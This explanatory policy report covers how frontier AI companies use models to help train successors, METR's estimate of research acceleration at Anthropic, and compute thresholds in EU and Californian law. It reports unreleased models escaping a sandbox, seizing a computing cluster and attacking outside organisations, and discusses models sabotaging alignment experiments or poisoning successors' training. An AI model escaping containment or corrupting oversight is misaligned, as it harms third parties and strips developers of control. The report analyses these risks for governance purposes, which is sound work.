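# Governing AI that helps train AI: thresholds, reporting and oversight

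## What is AI-assisted AI training, and why might it need its own rules?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems now use those systems to build the next ones. Models write code that trains their successors, produce and grade some of the material those successors learn from, and run experiments to find which methods work. Using AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI research and development is generally called automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held for company researchers, officials and academics. It applies the term to any use of AI that speeds up AI research, and reserves "full automation" for cases where AI systems drive the entire process.

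Much AI regulation focuses on products that customers can use. Automated AI research happens earlier, inside the company, and most arguments for separate rules start from that difference.

### How a frontier model is made

To build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, engineers first collect enormous quantities of text, code and images, then remove what is repetitive, wrong or harmful. No staff could read it all, so developers use language models for much of the sorting. Researchers use the term "LLM-as-a-judge" for having a language model make an assessment that once needed a person. Toner and colleagues found that developers were using this technique on a massive scale to filter training data, grade solutions and help with safety training.

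In pretraining, the next stage, the model works through the data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well. This is a training run, a computation that produces or changes a model, and it can occupy a large cluster of chips for weeks or months. AI helps by writing the code, making it run faster and fixing it when it fails. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude tested settings one at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimated that a person would have needed two to three days.

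The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the good ones. Much recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from a variety that uses "verifiable rewards". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) explains that this means a program can check automatically whether the answer is right. Each task needs an environment, a simulated setting with a goal and a way to keep score, and AI can now build these too. One company employee told the Georgetown workshop that they had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments, far more than one person could have written.

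Developers then evaluate the model by testing what it can do and whether it behaves dangerously. Models again grade many of the answers. Finally, managers decide whether to deploy the model, who can use it, and what safeguards to apply. They base these decisions partly on test results that other models helped produce.

All these stages involve choosing what to try. Anthropic separates engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (picking experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to do next). In mid-2026, it judged that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its ability to choose goals.

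### Assistance, leadership and self-improvement

People use "AI building AI" for three quite different arrangements, and a rule written for one of them will misfire on the others.

In the oldest arrangement, AI is a tool to which a researcher assigns part of a task before checking the result. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic calls the present-day version "collaboration", in which Claude does large chunks of work under close human direction.

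A model can also lead the work while people approve it. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision, and that by the company's own measure, Claude led about a quarter of its model research in August 2026. OpenAI's "research intern" falls somewhere between tool and leader. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company defines it as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As models take the lead, people move from directing each step to setting goals and approving outcomes. How effective their approval is as a check depends on how closely they have time to review the work.

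In full recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system designs and trains a more capable successor without human direction or approval, and the successor does the same. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

Fortune reports that some companies use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others mean only the fully autonomous kind. Two executives could describe the same laboratory, one saying that RSI has begun and the other that it is years away, and both be right. A statute that banned RSI in the loose sense would outlaw code assistants at every AI company, while a ban in the strict sense would cover nothing that any company has yet announced. It is more useful to define RSI as AI systems building more capable successors, which then do the same, and to call it *full* RSI when no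 human directs the process.

The idea is much older than the AI industry. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people could, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Salvaggio credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and the idea of a "seed AI" that starts the process.

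Company plans of the past year require less than Good did. They call for a machine that is skilled at AI research, even if it can do little else. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a deadline of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met the first deadline. Axios reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had argued in June that each version of Claude might soon build the next. However, Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that on the same weekend that OpenAI described its gains, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

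### Why rules about release miss it

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before a public release and sometimes without one. A rule that takes effect at release misses consequential automated research, because companies often use new models for research before releasing them. Toner and colleagues expect that developers may withhold their best models for longer as research automation becomes more important to their competitive position. They also note that the European Union's AI Act may not cover internal deployments outside the EU.

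In an early case, Anthropic appeared in April 2026 to attribute a large rise in staff productivity to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not then planning to release to the public. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that this was nearly the only direct public evidence on how much AI was accelerating research. It added that outsiders had no good way to judge this evidence, because they could not use the model and it seemed much better than any they could use.

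Unreleased models can also harm people outside the company. In July 2026, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models escaped the sandbox meant to contain them, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the incident in its August 2026 report on automated AI research. Rules that apply only when a model is released would not have covered it.

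### Two routes to harm

IFP draws on earlier research to distinguish two ways automation could raise the risks of AI. Dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than they otherwise would, leaving less time to prepare, and human oversight could weaken as people understand less of how models are made. The distinction matters for anyone writing rules because only the first risk requires progress to speed up. A laboratory could improve its models at today's pace while its staff understood each one less well than the last.

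Misuse, especially in cyber and biological attacks, is the clearest example of the first route. Models can already design functional viral genomes and outperform human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Defences against an engineered virus take time to develop and distribute, and faster AI progress leaves less time to do so. Software is a more hopeful case, because defenders with early access to a model can find and patch flaws before attackers get it. Weaker oversight adds a different danger, because if few people understand how a model was trained, a hazardous skill may go unnoticed until somebody uses it. Toner and colleagues also raise the possibility that a malicious actor could deliberately give a model unwanted goals.

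Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and the developers cannot reliably stop them. In July OpenAI could still shut its models out, because they were running on its own servers. Faster progress would make such escapes more likely if models improved more quickly than the monitoring around them. The risk from weaker oversight is worse, because a model with harmful tendencies, put in charge of building its successor, could undermine the safeguards meant for that successor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, an essay on tracking these effects, suggests that AI systems might sabotage experiments in alignment (the research that tries to make models pursue the goals people intend) or poison the training of later systems. The July episode is good evidence that containment can fail, but it is not evidence that models corrupt their successors. IFP argues for that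 further claim without giving a case of it happening.

AI-assisted AI training could also concentrate power. If a company's internal models pull far ahead of anything the public can use, the company gains an advantage in commerce, cyber operations or persuasion that nobody outside can match. Weaker oversight makes this worse, since outsiders cannot see what the company is doing and a laboratory that runs on AI labour has fewer employees in a position to object. IFP calls these risks speculative and supports them with historical examples, from the Dutch East India Company's violent nutmeg monopoly to Purdue Pharma's conduct over opioids. The examples show that companies abuse such advantages, but not whether automated research would create one.

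The seriousness of these concerns depends a good deal on whether automation accelerates AI progress, and experts at the Georgetown workshop disagreed about this. Some expected gains to compound. Others cited Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts become the bottleneck. If AI writes code instantly but people must still invent the research programmes, progress is limited by how fast people work, which would reduce the risk from both routes to harm. Researchers may also keep discovering new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. People would then remain central to the research, which would help with oversight, but progress could still be very rapid and dangerous capabilities could still arrive early. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished conference papers and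 the papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did not abandon approaches that had plainly failed. Even so, workshop participants broadly agreed that an explosive scenario is possible and that it justifies preparing now.

### What automation could offer

The largest claimed benefit is to science in general. Anthropic expects that systems able to automate AI research would have skills that carry over to other fields, and IFP lists faster economic growth and new cures among the possible gains. The main disagreement is over how well those skills would transfer. Some of the workshop's participants found it self-evident that an AI good at AI research would be good at most things, while others thought that each new field would require its own data and its own slow trial and error. Anthropic partly accepts the second view, remarking that more intelligence cannot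 reveal what a drug does over decades of use. The quickest gains should therefore come where simulation or automated laboratories can replace long waits for results.

Safety research could speed up as well. In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses and closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing costs. The result is impressive, but people had chosen the question and written the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The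 problem was also convenient because progress on it could be scored, which is not true of much safety research.

AI can also help people with oversight. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and the company calculated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. In Project Glasswing, a separate security effort, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks, so many that patching them became the bottleneck.

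A rule that stopped automated research would give up these gains along with the risks. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, nobody yet knows whether safety research and defensive tools would speed up as much as the development of dangerous capabilities.

### Thresholds and if-then rules

One response to that uncertainty is to write rules that apply only once a particular condition is met. A threshold is a stated level of some quantity, such as computing power, money or a test score, that triggers a duty or a review when a developer reaches it. An if-then rule sets out in advance what happens when the threshold is reached.

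As an invented example, *if* a model can complete 90 percent of a standard set of AI research tasks without help, *then* a named engineer must approve every training run that the model proposes. The rule does not apply below 90 percent.

IFP proposes this structure to make sense of "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance. One of its example thresholds is an AI system devising an efficient attack on a widely used form of encryption. If such a threshold were crossed, officials and companies would consider moving staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, society's defences or wider use of existing models.

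A threshold rule is attractive because people who disagree about the future can still agree on it. Someone who thinks AI will never reach the threshold gives up very little by accepting the rule. But the threshold has to be based on something both sides will recognise when it happens, and Toner and colleagues found that each camp had ways to explain away contrary evidence. They also warn that clear data on the hardest research tasks may appear only shortly before full automation. A threshold that requires proof could therefore take effect too late to be useful, but one set low enough to be safe would burden the ordinary coding tools researchers already use every day.

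## How much AI development is automated, and is it speeding progress up?

A threshold could be based on the share of AI development that AI systems carry out or on the rate at which models improve. People often confuse the two, but a company could hand nearly all its coding to AI and gain little speed if its researchers still spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Companies publish a good deal about the share of work AI does, but the best evidence on speed comes from one investigation of one company, which kept most of the underlying data secret.

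### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic grades the automation of its research and engineering from level 0, where AI has no part in the work, to level 5, where AI has full autonomy. At level 3, which Anthropic calls collaboration, people direct the AI closely, and at level 4 the AI leads under supervision.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gathers the published figures. Anthropic puts more than 90 percent of its work at level 3 or above. The share that AI leads rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. If the 90 and 26 percent figures describe the same month, about two-thirds of the work is at level 3, with a person closely involved.

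Under the report's definition of AI-led work, an agent that leads a task is still doing a task that somebody gave it. According to the report, senior staff also keep the go/no-go decisions on matters such as deployment. The jump in AI-led work therefore doesn't support Pistillo and colleagues' inference that companies are handing over important decisions, including safety assessments. The report's figures on review are more troubling. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

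The reported share of automated work is highest for coding. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's main codebase. Anthropic put the share above 80 percent in May 2026, and by November it had passed 90 percent. The May figure covers lines that reached production and that the company could trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include other machine-generated code. Its leaders had already publicly cited "90 percent or more", but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. A threshold based on code share would have to specify which counting method applies.

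OpenAI instead reports that, as of November 2026, its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures effort, not results, so a day an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as a day it spends finding a better training method. The ratio can't be converted into Anthropic's percentages, so a regulator couldn't tell from what the two companies publish which had automated more of its research.

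### Why code volume is a poor measure of progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they shouldn't be counted as four years of labour saved, because no company would have assigned someone to them for that long.

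Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies for research productivity, and others at METR disagree with his answer. One argument from the discussion of his analysis supposes that engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as planning and reading results, and that each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means either that AI has sped up the other work as well or that engineers now put less thought into each line. One participant illustrated the second case with a team that tests more product ideas because code is easier to produce, but finds good ones about as often as before.

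Staff estimates are lower. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report had little value as evidence about risk, because of its sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

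### Why automating 90 percent need not mean ten times the speed

As an example of Amdahl's law, suppose a research project needs 100 days of work and AI does 90 days' worth instantly. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project finishes ten times as fast. Further improvements in AI can't make it any faster as long as people do that remaining work at the old pace.

In general, if AI handles a share *p* of the original time and does that share *s* times as fast, then:

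speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If *p*, the share of the work that AI does, is 0.9, the overall speed-up can't exceed ten, however large *s*, the speed-up on that share, becomes. If AI does its share ten times as fast, a 100-day project takes 19 days, with 9 for AI's share and 10 for the rest, so the overall speed-up is about 5.3.

Limited computing power can lower the ceiling further. Suppose that 30 of the 90 automated days are spent running experiments on chips. An agent can write the experiments in seconds, but it can't make the chips run faster. The project then takes at least 30 + 10 = 40 days, so the speed-up is at most 2.5 times.

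The *p* in the formula is a share of time, not of tasks. If AI does nine tasks out of ten but the tenth used to take half the time, the speedup is at most twofold. Anthropic's figure of "more than 90 percent at level 3 or above" can't be used as *p*, because level 3 work still takes a lot of a person's time. At Anthropic, human review of code became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it. Pistillo and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure showing that Claude sessions are idle around 80 percent of the time, waiting for a person to respond.

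Automating 95 percent of the work instead of 90 percent raises the maximum speedup from ten times to twenty, and automating 99 percent raises it to a hundred. Companies will therefore want to automate the last human steps, which are likely to include the approvals that matter most for safety.

One weakness of the calculation is that it assumes researchers won't change how they work. With cheap agents, they might, for instance, have AI think longer about which experiments are worth using the chips for, then run fewer of them. Such changes could raise the ceiling, so finding out how fast a company is actually moving requires measurement.

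### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. For the assessment, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for data analysis. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and roughly fifteen interviews.

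METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of METR's evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company has not released. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale so that people can compare models that were given different tests. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

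The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because the estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Reasonable alternative methods gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and it wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

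Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that progress in the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived and no other change in pace. This would be much less alarming than a steady acceleration, since a company might get one jump simply by training a larger model, but Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. A pseudonymous forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and concluded that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well, which would still mean that Anthropic has sped up considerably.

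A different kind of measurement gives a similar result. METR also tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete with 50 percent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Anthropic reports that this length was doubling every seven months and now doubles about every four, which is 1.75 times as fast. The agreement is encouraging but limited evidence, because both measures use tasks with clear answers. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with models scoring too near the top to be told apart, and that it is uncertain how far the scores reflect wider real-world ability.

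METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found that AI working alone could not yet produce major advances in the steps of training that matter most, though the researchers it spoke to saw "signs of life". So if the doubling was real, it happened while people were still running the research.

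### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. To avoid helping other developers move faster, it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that it relied on redacted evidence, and it did so. The public can partly check the AECI calculation but can't check the 80 percent figure.

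An episode from the summer gives some reason to want more than a company's own summary. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that the overall speedup had plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The closeness to two mattered because Anthropic's own safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling, and METR judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning line. Anthropic also said in the private report that its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

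### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version.

The argument's premise is that a model's capability is the product of its training compute and the software improvements that get more out of each unit of compute. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, any speedup has to come from software. If compute and software had each supplied half of the earlier growth, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

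Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that software progress depends on the square root of each. If experiment compute is fixed, making software progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much research labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times, which is close to that figure, although the earlier criticisms of staff estimates also apply.

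Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that experiment compute is fixed. A company whose researchers become much more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips, since otherwise their extra ideas have to wait to be tested. Under Cotra's formula, a threefold gain in software could come from nine times the labour with the same compute, or from three times as much of both. Tadepalli uses a slightly different formula, from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. When growth in research compute is counted separately, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

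METR's confidence about training compute doesn't resolve this objection, because Tadepalli is talking about the chips that run experiments, not those that train the final model. But the objection partly depends on how one assigns credit. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably credit AI with the result. Tadepalli's argument casts doubt on the 80 percent figure but not on the doubling itself. It also gives regulators a reason to be wary of any rule that applies only to acceleration "caused by AI", since a company could still dispute the cause after everyone had agreed on how fast progress was.

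### The public index

Epoch AI's index covers models that outsiders can test, from all developers. It showed no speed-up in August 2026. In September, Epoch AI estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous high of 169, a gain equal to roughly four months of progress at that rate. In a brief on November 11, Epoch AI described the score as above the earlier trend.

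The August result is evidence against a large acceleration across the whole industry, but weaker evidence against a doubling inside Anthropic. The public index includes only released models, and METR's estimate for all developers was only 1.4, a change that would be hard to detect in less than a year of uneven releases. The November score is what we would expect if METR is right and the gains are now reaching the public, but it comes from a single model, and companies choose when to release. Several more results above the line would be much stronger evidence.

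### The sceptical case

Salvaggio's sceptical essay of November 2026 centres on judgement, which the agents in the conference-paper experiment lacked. Such agents can speed up a research programme that somebody else has designed, but they are poorly suited to running one.

Much of the evidence from Anthropic fits this. METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks, and so is Anthropic's most striking result. Asked to make a small training program run faster, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The goal and scoring method were fixed in advance, and Anthropic cautions against reading the result as a speed-up of real training.

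Anthropic has also tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The judge preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best model 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

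So Salvaggio seems right about what AI systems lack, at least as of the spring, though the gap is narrowing. Progress could still have sped up, because people can keep supplying the judgement while AI does everything around it, and Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Expectations inside the field have also been too low. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

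The sceptical case is stronger as a prediction. If judgement stays scarce, the bottleneck calculation applies and the gains should level off. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't compare it with Salvaggio's.

### Measurements that would settle more

Most of these disputes persist because the relevant numbers are private or because nobody collects them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for companies to track, some of which they could share confidentially with governments or auditors. Several concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The table lists the main metrics, with Chan and colleagues' view of how hard each would be for a company to collect.

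| Metric | What it would reveal | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Whether models *could* do the work, and whether safety research is harder to automate than capabilities research | Low |
| Randomised trials comparing human and AI work | The real gain, free of staff guesswork | High |
| Staff surveys | How much faster researchers believe they are, and whether safety teams gain as much as others | Low |
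| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far people have handed over the choices that matter most | Low |
| Researchers' use of time | Which steps still occupy people, and so where the bottlenecks are | Moderate |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many AI-made errors got past the checks | Highest |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AI systems work against the company's controls | Moderate |
| Researcher headcount | Whether AI is replacing staff, and how many remain to supervise it | Low |
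| Distribution of compute | What the chips are for, including experiments and safety work | Low |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to machines | Low |
| Lists of AI permissions | What agents can do without asking anyone | Low |

Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is reliable and that combinations are more informative. Capital share, for example, rises when machines replace researchers, but also when chips become more expensive. A company would have good reason to worry if AI's role in high-stakes decisions grew while reviewers were finding more defects in AI-made work, even though either trend alone might be harmless.

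The randomised trial would ordinarily be the best of these, but it is getting harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer models seem to speed up software developers, unlike those of early 2025, but that METR's trial design no longer gave reliable results. This makes operational records more valuable. Time records would identify the human bottleneck that the 90 percent calculation depends on. A breakdown of compute would do much to settle Tadepalli's dispute with METR and would show whether safety research is getting its share. METR had planned to check Anthropic's split between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

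## Can the computing power used in training decide who is regulated?

Companies disclose few of the figures that would show how far they have automated their research. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easier to obtain, and American, European and Californian lawmakers have all used it to decide which AI models their rules cover. It identifies the largest models reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to how much research AI systems are doing, and automated research will probably make it a worse guide to what models can do.

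### How to count the operations

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate a model's total. One starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

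*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, reports that chips usually run at 20 to 60 percent of their peak speed during training, because they spend time waiting for data or for earlier calculations. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If those chips ran at 40 percent of their peak, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days.

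The other method starts from the model. Each fragment of training text costs about six operations per weight, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights, so:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments

For the Meta model, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent. That margin is precise enough for most models when the legal thresholds are powers of ten.

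Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder. The European Commission counts pretraining, later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including data the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the total includes the compute used to generate all 100. Safety tests, the training of separate models that score answers, and most exploratory research don't count.

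### Why regulators liked it

Developers have found that models trained with more compute predict text better, and that the improvement follows regular curves called scaling laws. Compute therefore gives a rough forecast of a model's ability before the model exists. Erben and colleagues caution that compute forecasts average performance across many tasks much better than performance on any one of them.

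Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give several more practical reasons for using compute thresholds in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Compute is a number that developers can estimate before training and outsiders can verify afterwards. Frontier training also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. A regulator can apply the threshold with a short calculation, whereas testing a model for dangerous skills takes experts and time.

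Large training runs should also be hard to hide, because they use many chips and a cloud provider may have records of that use. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the regimes it compared, including the EU's, relied on figures companies reported themselves and had no independent technical means of checking them.

The threshold was meant to pick out models for closer study. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues call it a filter and argue that crossing it should lead to further scrutiny, not settle whether a model is dangerous. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) questioned 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Some valued compute thresholds because they are easy to measure and others thought companies could game them, but the experts widely agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

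### Where the lines are now

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 set the first threshold, requiring developers to report to the federal government if they used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which covered models that exceeded the same threshold and cost more than $100 million in computing to train, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

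California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, keeps the 10^26 threshold. As Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains, anyone who has trained a model above that threshold, or started to, is a "frontier developer", even if the model hasn't been released. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and must make additional disclosures. A state department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions.

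The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and is treated as posing systemic risk. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

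The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the 10^25 threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had already reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission could change it without new legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update by April 2026, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

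Erben and colleagues advised raising the threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations and using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 by August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. A regulator could study 25 models closely, but none has enough staff to do that for 2,000.

### Many small experiments

Suppose AI agents at a company run 1,000 experiments to find a better way of training, each using 10^23 FLOP. Together the experiments use 10^26 FLOP, which equals California's threshold for a model, but each uses only a hundredth of the compute that would trigger the EU's presumption. If the agents find a method that lets the company train its next model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, that model also falls below both thresholds.

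Whether the EU would count the experiments depends on the wording of one exclusion. The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and gives exploratory research into more efficient training as an example. If agents design the experiments, read the results and rewrite the training code, and no person learns anything, the exclusion, read literally, doesn't apply. The experiments would then count under the general rule that includes compute contributing to a model's capabilities. A company would reply that exploratory research is exactly what the exclusion describes. It could also have an employee read a summary so that it could claim a human had learnt from the experiments. The Commission could settle the question by revising its guidelines before a company relies on the exclusion.

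Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, creates another gap. The Commission doesn't count the compute that trained the larger model toward the smaller model's total. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early case in which a distilled model kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. A company could keep a very large model for its own research and sell a small distilled model whose official total is low.

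### Better models without a bigger pretraining run

Reinforcement learning counts toward the EU total, but it can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used only about 20 percent of its R1 model's training compute on the later stages that gave the model its reasoning skills. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on reinforcement learning and similar methods applied to a smaller model.

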